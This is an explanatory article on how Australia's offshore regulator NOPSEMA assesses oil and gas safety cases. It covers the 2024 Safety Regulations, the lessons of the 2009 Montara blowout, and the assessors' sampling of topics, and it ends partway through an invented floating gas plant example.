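# How Australia's Offshore Regulator NOPSEMA Assesses and Accepts Safety Cases

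## What is an offshore safety case, and why does a facility need one?

An offshore safety case is a document in which the company running an oil, gas or carbon-storage installation at sea describes the installation, identifies what could kill people on it, and argues with evidence that those dangers are under control. In Australia's Commonwealth waters, which lie beyond the coastal waters of the states and the Northern Territory, the company submits its safety case to the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), the federal regulator that has decided on safety cases since 2012. No work may start at the site until NOPSEMA has accepted the safety case.

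A production platform needs a safety case because it has pressurised flammable gas, machinery that could ignite it, and the crew's living quarters together on one structure surrounded by open sea.

The detailed rules are in the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024*, which the Federal Register of Legislation, the government's official database of laws, published in December 2024. These Safety Regulations took effect on 12 June 2025. According to their *Replacement Explanatory Statement*, they remake an earlier set from 2009 in substantially the same form and keep most of its numbering. The current text is a compilation dated 31 March 2026, which was still the latest version on the Register in late September 2026. Its section numbers match the 2024 text. The one amending instrument, the *Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Legislation (Repeal and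 Consequential Amendments) Regulations* (2025), changed only a cross-reference in the note to section 5.1, in the chapter on enforcement.

### What counts as a facility

The legal term for an offshore installation is "facility", which is defined more by use than by type of structure. NOPSEMA's *Facility definition includes an associated offshore place* (2023) explains the definition in Schedule 3 of the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage Act 2006. A vessel or structure, fixed or floating, is a facility while it is at a site in Commonwealth waters and is being used, or prepared, to recover, process, store or offload petroleum. Other qualifying uses are drilling or servicing a well, laying pipe, housing the workers of another facility, and erecting or dismantling a facility. A drilling rig therefore becomes a facility when it arrives at the site where it will work, and stops being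 one when its crew has finished the job and made it ready to sail or be towed.

Tugs, anchor handlers, supply boats and offtake tankers (the ships that carry the oil away) are not facilities. Section 1.6 of the Safety Regulations also lists narrow jobs, such as laying a cable or inspecting equipment with a remotely operated vehicle, that do not make a ship a facility. This exclusion applies only if the ship does no other work at the site that would make it one. A ship that lays a cable and then a petroleum pipe at the same site needs a safety case.

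In the 2024–25 financial year, 168 facilities were subject to safety case levies, which fund this part of the regulator's work. NOPSEMA's *2024–25 Cost Effectiveness Report* breaks the facilities down by type. The table below combines its three classes of platform into one.

| Type of facility | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pipelines | 59 | 79 |
| Platforms | 22 | 23 |
| Installations not normally attended | 11 | 11 |
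| Floating production, storage and offloading vessels | 10 | 10 |
| Floating storage and offloading vessels | 2 | 0 |
| Floating liquefied natural gas plants | 1 | 1 |
| Mobile drilling units | 13 | 9 |
| Pipe-laying vessels | 16 | 11 |
| Multi-purpose vessels | 14 | 17 |
| Other vessels or structures | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **152** | **168** |

Pipelines make up nearly half the list and account for all of its growth, as the number of other entries fell from 93 to 89. The platforms, floating production plants and drilling rigs that most people would picture total 43.

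These are counts of facilities, and there may be fewer safety cases because section 2.24 allows one case to cover several facilities. The International Regulators Forum, a group of offshore safety regulators, lists about 91 pipelines and 6 vessels in the Australian entry of its *Member Country Profile*, dated January 2023. The levy table for that year lists 75 pipelines and 23 pipe-laying and multi-purpose vessels. Timing may explain the difference in vessels, because a construction ship is a facility only while it is on site, but the difference in pipelines is harder to explain.

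### The operator, and the rule against starting early

Each facility has one registered operator, nominated by the facility's owner or by the titleholder (the holder of the government title to explore, produce or store gas in that area). Under section 2.3, NOPSEMA may register the nominee only if it has, or will have, day-to-day management and control of the facility. NOPSEMA must also consider whether the nominee is able to do an operator's job, a requirement that the 2024 rewrite strengthened. As a result, the company that runs the facility is responsible for its safety case. If an oil company holds the title to a field and hires another firm to manage the production vessel, that firm must write the safety case.

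Registration comes first because, as NOPSEMA's *Safety case lifecycle management* (2025) advises operators, only a registered operator may submit a safety case. (A company registered as the proposed replacement for an existing operator may submit one too.)

The central prohibition, in section 2.44, is that nobody may carry out a "facility activity" in Commonwealth waters unless a safety case in force for the facility provides for that activity. The term covers construction, installation, operation, modification, maintenance, decommissioning and any other work at the facility. For example, an operator with an accepted case for producing gas can't rely on it to dismantle the platform unless the case also covers dismantling.

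Breach is a strict liability offence, so a prosecutor need not prove intent, and it carries a fine of up to 100 penalty units, the standard measure for federal fines. A separate civil penalty can reach 1,000 units. Section 2.45 applies the same penalties to work done contrary to the accepted case. However, NOPSEMA may consent in writing to a departure from the case if it is satisfied that no significant new or increased risk will follow, and it may grant exemptions. Building a facility in a shipyard does not require a safety case, even if the yard is in Australia.

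### The three parts

Section 2.5 divides a safety case into descriptions of the facility, the formal safety assessment, and the safety management system.

The facility description covers the layout, the activities that will or may take place, and the measures that control the dangers. The operator must identify which of those measures are critical to safety. For a pipeline, the description also gives the route, the composition of what will flow through the pipe, and the safe operating limits.

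The formal safety assessment covers only major accident events (MAEs), which are events connected with the facility that could kill more than one person at or near it. A natural event such as a cyclone can be an MAE. A fall from a ladder is not one, even though it might well kill the person on it, and neither is an oil spill that endangers no one. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause an MAE, assess the likelihood and consequences of each possible event, and name the controls needed to reduce the risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The assessment also includes the emergency response plan.

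The safety management system must cover all risks to people at the facility, including those from the ladder. Through it, the operator continually finds and assesses hazards, reduces the risks, and maintains the equipment that controls them. The operator must also show that it has effective means of implementing the system and finding its deficiencies.

The ALARP test applies to all three parts, but the definitions in section 1.5 do not include it. Under the usual reading, which comes from British workplace law, a company must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and trouble of the next measure would be grossly out of proportion to the safety it would add. This differs from a fixed limit on risk. A company could be well below any level of danger that the public would find alarming and still be in breach because it failed to make a cheap improvement.

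### One hazard, followed through

On a platform that compresses gas piped from a neighbouring field, the hazard is flammable gas under pressure. If a gasket fails, gas could fill the space around the compressor, ignite on a hot surface and explode, killing several people. Because that outcome is possible, the leak is a potential major accident event (MAE) and goes into the formal safety assessment.

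The operator then has to estimate how likely the event is and how bad it would be. That depends on the number of joints, how often such joints leak, how large the cloud could grow before anyone noticed, what might ignite it, and how many people work or sleep within reach. The Regulations require a "detailed and systematic" assessment but don't prescribe a method.

The operator then sets out its controls under several required headings. A fire and explosion analysis under section 2.17 must evaluate a range of measures for detecting and preventing fires, including both automatic and manual systems. Section 2.12 requires adequate means of isolating the gas held in the equipment and relieving its pressure in an emergency, and section 2.19 requires alarms, back-up power and emergency shut-down. The incoming pipe could keep feeding a fire after everything on the platform had stopped, so section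 2.21 requires shut-down valves that the crew can operate effectively, a fail-safe way of isolating the pipeline if other devices fail, and a stated frequency for testing the valves. Permits to work (section 2.10) control welding near live gas. In case these controls fail, the evacuation analysis in section 2.16 must consider escape routes, alternatives for when those are blocked, a temporary refuge and life rafts.

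The operator sets performance standards for the controls that manage MAEs. A standard might require a particular valve to close within a set number of seconds of an alarm. Without such a standard, nobody can test the operator's claim that it has a shut-down valve.

Finally, in the ALARP argument, the operator explains why it chose these controls and why it has not added more. As an invented example, suppose an ignited leak is expected once in 10,000 years and would kill ten people. That averages one death per thousand years of operation. A further control that halved the frequency would avert one death every two thousand years. If the control is a few extra gas detectors, the operator would struggle to justify leaving them out. If it means moving the living quarters to a separate platform, the operator can argue that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, but it has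 to support that argument with reasons and evidence.

The same move would cost far less while the platform is still being designed. Since June 2025, anyone proposing a new production or carbon-storage facility has had to send NOPSEMA a design notification before construction begins. The notification must explain which design options the company considered and how the chosen one reduces MAE risks to ALARP. NOPSEMA comments while there is still time to change the design.

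Once the platform is running, even a small leak can be reportable. Under section 2.41, an uncontrolled release of more than one kilogram of hydrocarbon vapour is a "dangerous occurrence", which the operator must report whether or not the vapour ignites.

### Proving safety instead of following a list

A legislature could instead have chosen prescriptive regulation, for example by requiring every gas platform to carry detectors of a certain type at a certain spacing and sending inspectors to count them. Such rules are clear and quick to check. But a company can comply with every one of them and still have an unsafe platform, because whoever wrote them had a different platform in mind.

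The IRF profile calls Australia's offshore duties "performance based". The law sets the required result, and the operator chooses how to achieve it and must justify that choice. This suits facilities that range from unattended structures to floating gas plants, and it makes the company that knows the equipment best responsible for the analysis. But it also makes the regulator's job much harder. Much of the Regulations' wording depends on terms such as "adequate" and "effective", so NOPSEMA needs people who can tell an adequate shut-down system from a well-written description of a poor one. A later section covers what the assessors check.

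The regime still includes some prescriptive rules. The requirement for fail-safe pipeline isolation is fairly specific, and section 3.4 prohibits the use of certain hazardous substances except in circumstances that the Regulations permit. Under section 2.7, the operator must also list every Australian and international engineering standard it applies, but meeting a standard serves as evidence in the operator's argument and is not sufficient by itself.

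### Who is responsible after acceptance

The operator remains responsible for safety after NOPSEMA accepts its safety case. Under section 2.29, neither that acceptance nor the operator's compliance with the safety case reduces the operator's duties under the Act. The main duty, in clause 9 of Schedule 3, is to take all reasonably practicable steps to make the facility, and the work on it, safe for anyone at or near it. A contractor in control of part of the facility has its own duty in addition to the operator's.

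So acceptance permits the operator to work but gives it no immunity. After an explosion, an operator could not defend itself against a charge under clause 9 simply by showing that NOPSEMA had accepted the safety case, or that the crew had followed it exactly. NOPSEMA can also accept a case without guaranteeing the platform's safety. It calls the safety case a "living" document, and the operator must revise it when circumstances change and at least every five years.

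### The other plans NOPSEMA decides on

A safety case covers risks to people at a facility. NOPSEMA must also accept two other documents before the activity begins. A well operations management plan covers well integrity, meaning whether the barriers that hold oil and gas in the rock will continue to work. An environment plan covers harm to the sea and marine life, and the impacts must be both ALARP and "acceptable". The titleholder submits these two plans, whereas the facility's operator, often a different company, submits the safety case. The plans also fall under separate regulations. On 31 March 2026, new regulations for well plans replaced those from 2011.

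A single accident, such as a well blowout during drilling, can fall under all three documents. The rig's safety case covers the danger to the crew, the well plan covers the failed barriers, and the environment plan covers the spreading oil. In 2024–25 NOPSEMA received 114 safety cases (16 new and 98 revised), 54 well plans and 28 environment plans. It also decides on safety management systems for diving companies, and received two that year.

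## Was NOPSEMA created because of the Montara blowout?

NOPSEMA was created only partly because of the Montara blowout. It got its name, its environmental duties and its present form after the blowout, which began on 21 August 2009 at the Montara oil field in the Timor Sea. But offshore operators had been writing safety cases since 1996, and a national authority had been deciding whether to accept them since January 2005. The federal government had also announced, sixteen days before the blowout, that it wanted a national petroleum regulator.

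A separate regulator from the one that accepted safety cases approved the Montara well, and it relied on a different document. But that document worked on much the same principle as a safety case, so Montara is still a warning about the safety case method.

### From Piper Alpha to a national safety regulator

The idea came from Britain. In 1988 gas condensate leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the British rules had treated all platforms alike. Government inspectors enforced one set of regulations everywhere, and nobody required an operator to work out systematically what could go wrong on its own platform. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the British government accepted them all. The main one was that each operator should write a safety case. Borthwick (2010), in *Report of the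 Montara Commission of Inquiry*, traces the Australian regime back to that recommendation. (David Borthwick was the commissioner whom the federal government appointed after the blowout.)

A committee set up by the Australian government recommended in 1991 that the country follow Britain on safety cases, and regulations made in 1996 put them into law for Commonwealth waters. Those regulations already contained much of the current system, including the offence of doing work contrary to the safety case.

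Australia still had no single authority to run the system. Under a 1979 settlement, the states and the Northern Territory control petroleum within three nautical miles of the coast, and federal law applies beyond that. But in the federal waters off each state, the state's minister administered the federal law day to day as the "Designated Authority". The federal and state ministers formed the "Joint Authority", which made major decisions, such as granting exploration permits. An operator with platforms off two states therefore dealt with two sets of officials administering the same federal law.

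In 1999 the federal government commissioned a review of how well this arrangement worked for safety. Its key recommendation, according to NOPSEMA's *Our history*, was a single safety regulator for Commonwealth waters. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2003, and the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority (NOPSA) started work in January 2005. NOPSA took over responsibility for the health and safety of people working offshore, including safety cases, while the Designated Authorities remained responsible for wells and the environment.

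### Calls for a bigger regulator before Montara

That division meant the regulator accepted a drilling rig's safety case but did not approve the design of the well underneath, even though a blowout can kill everyone on the rig.

In June 2008 a pipeline ruptured and exploded at Varanus Island, off Western Australia. Kym Bills and David Agostini reviewed offshore safety regulation for the federal government with that accident in mind. In their report, a year after the explosion, they found "a confusing mishmash of jurisdictional, legal, process and regulatory interfaces", made worse by poor relationships among the regulators. They supported the safety case approach but wanted NOPSA to be responsible for the integrity of the whole facility. Four reports in about three years, including theirs, recommended expanding NOPSA's role in this way.

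Another of the four came from the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. Its *Review of Regulatory Burden on the Upstream Petroleum (Oil and Gas) Sector* (2009) arose because the heads of Australia's governments had named petroleum in 2008 as an industry in which overlapping regulation threatened to hold back economic activity. The review proposed a new National Offshore Petroleum Regulator to handle exploration permits, production licences, pipelines and environmental approvals. NOPSA would stay separate so that it could concentrate on safety, but would also become responsible for the integrity of wells.

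The industry was interested in a national regulator too. Its main lobby group, the Australian Petroleum Production & Exploration Association, devoted a section of its 2008 submission, *Productivity Commission Review of the Regulatory Burden*, to the idea, which it described as "extending the NOPSA model".

Reform was already under way, mostly for reasons of efficiency, when the Montara well blew out. *Reducing regulatory burden on the upstream petroleum sector* reports that on 5 August 2009 Martin Ferguson, the federal minister for resources and energy, announced that the government intended to establish a national regulator. According to the Australian National Audit Office, the federal auditor, his plan to add well integrity to the safety regulator's duties dates from the same month.

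### What went wrong at Montara

The Montara field lies about 250 kilometres off Australia's north-west coast. PTTEP Australasia, a subsidiary of a Thai oil company, was drilling five wells there with a hired rig, the *West Atlas*. The company worked on the wells in batches, so the rig's derrick spent long periods away from each one. Until a well is ready to produce, physical barriers must hold back the oil and gas. The industry standard was two barriers, in case one failed.

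The first barrier in the H1 well was cement. Drillers line a well with steel pipe, called casing, and pump cement down the inside, out at the bottom and up around the outside. Some of the cement stays in the lowest section, the casing shoe, and sets there to form a seal. When the crew cemented H1's casing in March 2009, plugs and valves that should have controlled the flow failed, and the crew pumped too much fluid in behind the cement, which probably ruined the seal. The company's own standards required a pressure test of the shoe, but the crew did not do one that met them. The company's daily drilling report recorded the problems, but senior staff did not see what they meant.

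PTTEP chose two caps as further barriers to close the well while the rig was away. An internal form estimated that using a cap instead of a cement plug would save US$50,000 in rig time. The manufacturer later told Borthwick that the cap was meant to protect the casing threads from corrosion, not to hold back a blowout. The crew installed only one of the two caps and did not test it in place.

When the rig came back in August, the crew found corroded threads where the missing cap should have been. They took off the other cap to clean the threads, and the company's well construction manager decided not to put it back. The derrick then moved to another well, leaving H1 open to the air with only the untested cement holding back the reservoir. PTTEP expected to leave it like that for four or five days, but the well blew out after 15 hours.

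At 5.30 am on 21 August, a small burst of oil and gas came up and subsided. About two hours later, a column of oil, fluid and gas came out through the top deck of the platform and hit the underside of the rig. The blowout preventer, a set of valves that can shut a well in an emergency, was over another well with the derrick, and there was no time to bring it back. The companies evacuated 69 people.

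It took just over ten weeks to stop the flow. PTTEP brought in a second rig from Singapore to drill a relief well, which had to hit a pipe 244 millimetres wide, 2.6 kilometres below the seabed. The drillers hit it on about the fifth attempt, on 1 November, and the flow stopped on 3 November. Borthwick described the blowout as the worst of its kind in the history of Australia's offshore petroleum industry. Patches of oil may have affected up to 90,000 square kilometres at various times.

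He mainly blamed PTTEP, saying its operation of the field did not come within a "bulls roar" of sensible practice. Years later, NOPSEMA had trouble at the same field over the production vessel *Montara Venture*.

### Who had approved the well

The federal minister was legally the responsible authority. Montara is in the waters of the Territory of Ashmore and Cartier Islands, which belongs to no state, so no state minister shared the responsibility. In August 2008 the minister delegated daily decisions on wells to the Northern Territory's resources department in Darwin. The department's director of energy signed the approvals but lacked the technical background to judge them. He relied on one engineer, the only person in the department whom colleagues considered qualified.

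PTTEP, then called Coogee Resources, sent the department its well operations management plan for H1 in November 2008. The plan included the company's well construction standards. The company also needed approval for each major step, and two of those approvals mattered most.

In March 2009 PTTEP applied to suspend the well (close it temporarily) with caps instead of a cement plug. It received preliminary approval in 30 minutes. The engineer had first heard of using these caps as the only secondary barrier a few weeks earlier, in an application for a neighbouring well. He had recommended approving that application without seeing the manufacturer's instructions or a risk assessment. He did not check any of the applications against PTTEP's own standards.

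In July the company submitted its programme for drilling and completing the five wells, and the department approved it six days later. The programme left H1 open with only one barrier for at least 36 hours. The regulators in Victoria and Western Australia told Borthwick they probably would not have approved it.

The department did little to check what happened after its approvals. The engineer relied on daily reports and emails from the company, and did not have time to read even those properly. The Northern Territory Government told the inquiry that it had not physically inspected the rig or the platform before the blowout. At the hearings, the director of energy accepted that "tick and flick" was a fair description of how his office assessed applications. Borthwick called the department's approach "minimalist" and its relationship with PTTEP far too comfortable. He had some sympathy for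 a small government trying to hire specialists whom oil companies could pay much more. But the Territory collected about A$2.2 million a year in petroleum fees, leaving aside one exceptional year, and budgeted about A$0.9 million a year for regulation, so it could have afforded more staff.

The Northern Territory Government contested the criticism, complaining in its *Northern Territory Submissions on Chapter 3 of the Draft Report* (2010) that one draft finding was "couched in prejudicial terms". The Territory's resources minister made a stronger point after the final report came out. In *Statement on Montara Commission of Inquiry Report*, Vatskalis (2010) stressed Borthwick's finding that the approved well control practices would most likely have prevented the blowout if PTTEP had followed them.

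That finding seems to clash with Borthwick's view that the department should have rejected the July programme, but I think both can be right. If PTTEP had tested and repaired the cement as its standards required, a single barrier would probably have held for 36 hours, so the department did not directly cause the blowout. But the department approved a programme that provided no second barrier in case the company got the first one wrong, which it did.

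### Was it a failure of safety case assessment?

NOPSA had accepted a safety case for the *West Atlas* in August 2007 and had inspected the rig four times since and found no safety problems. It had not inspected the wellhead platform, which had no living quarters and was not yet producing. It also did not examine the integrity of the wells at Montara or any other field, because it regarded that as the Designated Authorities' job.

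The division of responsibility was less clear on paper. A memorandum of understanding between NOPSA and the Northern Territory department made the department responsible for approving well plans, drilling programmes and suspensions, but it also provided for NOPSA to review the safety issues associated with well integrity, casing design and well control. Western Australia's transport department complained to the inquiry that NOPSA interpreted its role too narrowly. Borthwick sided with NOPSA. The well regulations had no provision for sending a well plan to NOPSA, and both agencies understood that wells were the department's responsibility.

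So the failure at Montara was in a duty that NOPSA did not then hold, and Borthwick did not attribute it to the assessment of a safety case. He also wrote that he had received no information to suggest that NOPSA's rig inspections were inadequate, which is weaker than finding that they were good.

The case also shows a risk of letting companies write their own rules. Until 2004, specific rules required drillers to pressure-test a casing shoe after cementing it, notify the authority of a suspected faulty cement job, and use cement plugs when suspending a well. PTTEP did none of these things properly at H1. The 2004 regulations had replaced those rules with a plan in which each company explained how it would follow "good oilfield practice". The engineer in Darwin took that phrase to mean whatever the industry generally accepted, which left him little basis for refusing an application.

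Borthwick thought that regulation might have moved too far from fixed rules, but he did not want to bring back the old list of rules. He worried that detailed rules would discourage new technology and encourage box-ticking. He recommended a few minimum requirements, above all two tested barriers whenever a well is not producing, and a regulator that asked many more questions. A company that wanted to depart from the minimum would have to show that the well would be at least as secure.

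Borthwick and NOPSA disagreed about how closely such a regulator should work with the companies. Western Australian officials attended operators' planning and hazard meetings. NOPSA argued that doing the same would take up scarce staff time, make the operator's responsibility less clear and make it harder to judge a proposal independently after helping to shape it. Borthwick replied that a regulator could manage those risks with clear rules of conduct. He had watched PTTEP's staff give evidence and believed that hearing people discuss their operations could reveal weaknesses that would not show in a written plan.

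### What changed after the inquiry

Ferguson released the report on 24 November 2010, along with a draft response, and announced the plan for NOPSEMA. In a statement published by Scoop, he said that the existing rules were effective but that the operator and the regulator had failed to follow them. The main reform was therefore to change who administered the rules.

Parliament had already amended the law in November 2010 to make NOPSA responsible for the integrity of wells and facilities, and NOPSA took over well plans in April 2011. This change would probably have happened without Montara, since the minister had announced it in August 2009. In September 2011 Parliament passed the law establishing NOPSEMA, which also took on environmental management from 1 January 2012. The new National Offshore Petroleum Titles Administrator (NOPTA) took over the administration of titles, while the Joint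 Authority kept the power to grant them.

The table shows who was responsible for each function in Commonwealth waters, and what the Productivity Commission had proposed before the blowout.

| Function | 1996–2004 | 2005 to early 2011 | 2009 proposal | Since January 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety cases | States and Territory | NOPSA | NOPSA | NOPSEMA |
| Well integrity | States and Territory | States and Territory | NOPSA | NOPSEMA |
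| Environmental management | States and Territory | States and Territory | New petroleum regulator | NOPSEMA |
| Administration of titles | States and Territory | States and Territory | New petroleum regulator | NOPTA |

The inquiry's influence is clearest in the last two rows. Under the Productivity Commission's plan, the body that licensed oil production would also have decided on its environmental effects. Borthwick wanted one independent authority to regulate safety, wells and the environment, with licensing policy and industry promotion left to government departments. He argued that a regulator whose parent department also promotes drilling faces a conflict of interest, and that two national regulators would create new gaps and disagreements.

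The Productivity Commission wanted to keep NOPSA separate because other objectives might distract it from safety. Borthwick saw little conflict between the objectives, since a badly controlled well threatens both the crew and the sea. He suggested the law could give safety priority where they did conflict. The government adopted his overall structure.

The Australian Government (2017) reports that it accepted 92 of the Montara inquiry's 105 recommendations, noted ten and rejected three. Some of the resulting changes took years. Higher criminal penalties and new civil ones took effect in October 2014. At the time of the blowout, a company that continued work on a well without controlling a known hazard had risked a fine of A$5,500, while a rig cost A$500,000 to A$1 million a day to run. From January 2016, well plans had to meet the same ALARP test as safety cases.

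NOPSEMA's authority has a geographical limit. The Productivity Commission's study, *Regulatory burden on the upstream petroleum (Oil and gas) sector*, had called for a regulator covering all Commonwealth, state and territory waters, including islands. *Australia's Offshore Petroleum Regulatory Framework* explains that the government's proposal for NOPSEMA covered only the area beyond three nautical miles. Inside that line, each state and the Northern Territory keeps its own powers unless its parliament passes a law conferring them on the national regulator. A state can therefore give NOPSEMA its safety powers while continuing to regulate other matters itself, and a pipeline from a Commonwealth field to the shore can still pass from one regulator to another.

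## What do NOPSEMA's assessors check?

NOPSEMA's assessors check that a safety case contains everything the Safety Regulations require, and they test its reasoning closely on selected points. They do not normally check whether the operator's statements about the facility are true.

The engineer who approved the Montara well had little guidance beyond the phrase "good oilfield practice", but NOPSEMA's staff have a written procedure, the *Safety Case Assessment Policy*, dated 8 July 2025. It supplements the more general *Assessment Policy* (2024), which also covers well plans and environment plans.

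### Before the safety case arrives

NOPSEMA and the operator of a new facility start talking well before there is a safety case to assess. The Act gives NOPSEMA the job of advising on offshore health and safety as well as enforcing the rules. Where it thinks it appropriate, NOPSEMA therefore draws up a plan for engaging with the operator, which can run from the design stage until work begins.

Assessors start with the design notification, if the facility needs one. Before notification became compulsory in June 2025, companies could choose whether to ask NOPSEMA to look at an early design. The scheme covers new production and carbon-storage facilities, as well as existing structures that a company converts to a different function, such as from producing gas to storing carbon dioxide. It generally excludes mobile drilling rigs and construction vessels because they do not produce, process or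 store petroleum.

Besides comparing the design options, the company must explain how the structure will withstand foreseeable forces, how it would stay sound enough after damage to protect the crew, and how a contractor could eventually dismantle it. The company also provides a first list of the operations, procedures and equipment that are critical to safety. Under NOPSEMA's *Design Notification Scheme Assessment Policy* (2025), the company should have chosen a single option by this point, because it has to explain how that design reduces risk to ALARP.

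NOPSEMA has 90 days to send written comments on the notification, not counting time spent waiting for information it has requested. It can't accept, approve or reject the notification. If the company sends too little, NOPSEMA can only ask for more. After 180 days without the information, it will normally close the assessment and comment on what it has. The company pays for the time NOPSEMA spends.

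NOPSEMA's comments matter later, when it assesses the safety case. The safety case must include the notification and the comments, and for each comment the operator must either describe how it changed the design or explain why it didn't. NOPSEMA then has to be satisfied that the design adequately addresses the matters it raised. Presumably a good enough reason can satisfy it that the original design was adequate. But a company that ignores a comment, for example about the position of the living quarters, risks building a facility that NOPSEMA will later refuse to let it operate.

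The industry supported a formal scheme but objected to the timing in the draft regulations. In *Input to the Offshore Petroleum and Greenhouse Gas Storage (Safety) Regulations 2024* (2024), the lobby group Australian Energy Producers complained that companies would have to submit during the "concept select phase", before they had worked out much of the detail the draft demanded. It also warned that companies may cancel or rework projects at that stage, which would waste everyone's effort. The final regulations dropped the phrase "concept select phase" and require companies to submit before construction starts and early enough for NOPSEMA's comments to influence the final design decision. The window is still fairly narrow, because a design detailed enough to assess is already becoming expensive to change.

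The scheme is also a compromise of sorts between the positions Borthwick and NOPSA took after Montara. NOPSEMA gets involved early but puts its views in writing, and the company can still disagree.

The operator and NOPSEMA must also agree on the scope of the validation, meaning which parts of the facility an independent expert will examine and against which standards. The operator ordinarily can't submit a safety case until they agree. An operator can submit earlier if the facility is being built outside the waters NOPSEMA regulates, such as in a foreign shipyard, but NOPSEMA may decline to assess the case until the scope is settled. According to NOPSEMA's *Validation Guideline* (2025), the law sets no time limit for reaching agreement and no procedure for resolving a dispute. A disagreement could therefore delay a project for a long time before the statutory assessment period begins.

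### The pre-assessment and the lead assessor

NOPSEMA first does a pre-assessment, which is mostly clerical and does not judge the quality of the safety case. Staff confirm that the submission gives the sender's details, that the sender is an operator, and that it is clear which provision the submission falls under. They also check that NOPSEMA has agreed to the validation scope, where one is needed, and that there is an electronic copy, which NOPSEMA prefers. If the submission fails these checks, NOPSEMA may return it or delay the start of the assessment.

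A lead assessor then decides what the assessment will cover, manages it and acts as the operator's point of contact. The lead assessor also judges whether the safety case is adequate, with help from a team that has, or can call on, the necessary technical and operational experience. NOPSEMA's directors review the findings to keep the methods consistent across operators. If the team finds a problem serious enough to threaten acceptance, it must tell the operator as soon as possible.

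The lead assessor also decides where to put the effort. Larger and more complex cases get more people. The team concentrates on the equipment and activities that contribute most to the risk, and on the most important controls. NOPSEMA acknowledges that its staff may not examine every aspect of a submission in detail in the time the law allows. They aim for "sufficient assurance" to make a decision.

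### The legal test

Section 2.26 of the Safety Regulations sets out the criteria for a new safety case. The case must be appropriate to the facility and its activities and have the required contents for each stage of the facility's life that it covers. If NOPSEMA has required a validation, the validation must give the necessary assurance and come from competent people with access to the data. If the facility needed a design notification, the operator must have dealt with NOPSEMA's comments.

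NOPSEMA must accept a case that meets these criteria. It can't refuse one because it would have preferred a different design, or because it thinks the gas field shouldn't be developed. It also can't accept a case that fails one criterion because the rest is excellent. But it can accept a case for some stages and not others, for example allowing installation but not yet operation.

The safety case must include the controls that the operator has identified as necessary to reduce the risk to ALARP. An assessor therefore has to decide whether the operator has identified the right controls. In practice, this means forming a view on the risk itself, even though section 2.26 does not directly require the assessor to decide whether the facility is safe or its risks are ALARP.

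NOPSEMA applies these criteria in what it calls a three-part assessment, although the table that sets it out now has a fourth part for design notifications. The assessment starts with a general check of the whole document. For example, if a drilling contractor reuses one rig's safety case for a sister rig with a different blowout preventer, the case is not appropriate to the facility, even if it has every required heading. The general check also includes requirements for medical supplies, the control of drugs and, since June 2025, measures to prevent sexual harassment and bullying.

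### What assessors always examine in detail

Assessors look closely at a few of the requirements in every safety case. One, new in the 2024 regulations, is the operator's list of safety-critical controls. Damage to a listed control is a reportable dangerous occurrence, and the operator may have to revise its safety case if it loses one. Operators therefore have some incentive to keep the list short, so assessors have to look for missing controls as well as check the listed ones.

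Australian Energy Producers complained that the draft did not make clear which controls were "critical". Operators already treated every control in the formal safety assessment as necessary, so it was unclear what the new label added. The lobby group suggested defining a safety-critical element as a part whose failure would cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. The final regulations contain no such definition. According to the explanatory statement on the Federal Register of Legislation, the term covers parts of a facility, including hardware, systems and software. But the regulations refer to "technical and other control measures", which could be read to include a procedure. Assessors may have to decide case by case whether a procedure counts.

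Assessors next follow the formal safety assessment from the list of hazards through to the choice of controls. Whether the list is complete is probably the hardest thing to judge, because nothing in the document shows that a hazard is missing. Assessors have to know enough about similar facilities to notice the omission.

Assessors must examine whether the safety management system is comprehensive and integrated, and whether it reduces risks to ALARP. The operator's arrangements for inspecting, testing and maintaining its physical controls are a separate requirement that does not always get a detailed examination. Assessors cover it in the general check and may go further when they sample particular topics. It gets more weight in five-yearly revisions, because the operator must then include a standalone description of how it will keep its controls in working order.

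Finally, assessors check that the operator has consulted the workforce, including contractors' employees. Under section 2.11, the operator must show that people who work at the facility, or are likely to, took an effective part in developing the safety case. It must also show that it will keep consulting them so that they can form informed opinions about the dangers. The operator must document the consultation, but the records need not be in the safety case.

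This requirement is partly about fairness to the people at risk, but it also brings in knowledge that onshore engineers may lack. A maintenance technician may know that a valve sticks in cold weather or that crews prop open a certain fire door. If a facility doesn't exist yet, the operator may have hired only a few of the people who will work on it. The regulations allow for this by counting only the workers whom the operator can identify before it develops the case.

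### Sampling the rest

Assessors check a sample of the technical detail behind these requirements because nobody could check all of it. For a new safety case or a five-yearly revision, they choose at least three topics and follow each one through the relevant requirements. At least two should be specific major accident events (MAEs) wherever possible. They may choose fewer topics if the case covers only a small part of one stage and involves few MAEs. For other revisions, the choice depends on what the operator is changing.

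Under the policy, assessors should consider the level of risk, the uncertainty, any novel technology, and when and where the activities will take place, and should draw on earlier assessments, inspections and investigations. A sample chosen this way is much more useful than a random one. If an assessor examined two of a case's 20 MAEs at random, and the operator had made a serious mistake in just one of the 20, the chance of picking it would be 10 per cent. If five contained serious mistakes, the chance of picking at least one would be about 45 per cent, and if ten did, about 76 per cent. Random sampling would therefore be fairly good at exposing an operator whose work is poor throughout, but it would usually miss an isolated error. To catch one, the assessor has to guess well where it is likely to be.

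### Three topics for a floating gas plant

In this invented example, a new floating plant draws gas from seabed wells, cools it to about −162°C to liquefy it, and stores it in the hull until a tanker collects it. About 120 people live on board. The plant is moored in a cyclone-prone area and can disconnect from its riser, the pipe that brings gas up from the seabed. A lead assessor might choose the following topics.

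The first is a leak from the liquefaction equipment. It is an obvious choice because the risk is high and the technology is fairly new offshore. Section 2.17 requires the operator to identify the types of fire and explosion that could occur. The assessor would check whether the operator had also considered what happens before anything ignites, since liquefied gas is cold enough to crack ordinary steel. The assessor would ask where the estimate of leak frequency came from. NOPSEMA's levy figures include only one floating liquefied gas plant, so the operator may have used data from onshore plants, where the equipment is further apart and doesn't move with the waves. The assessor would also ask which controls the operator had listed as critical, and why it had rejected wider gaps between the processing units.

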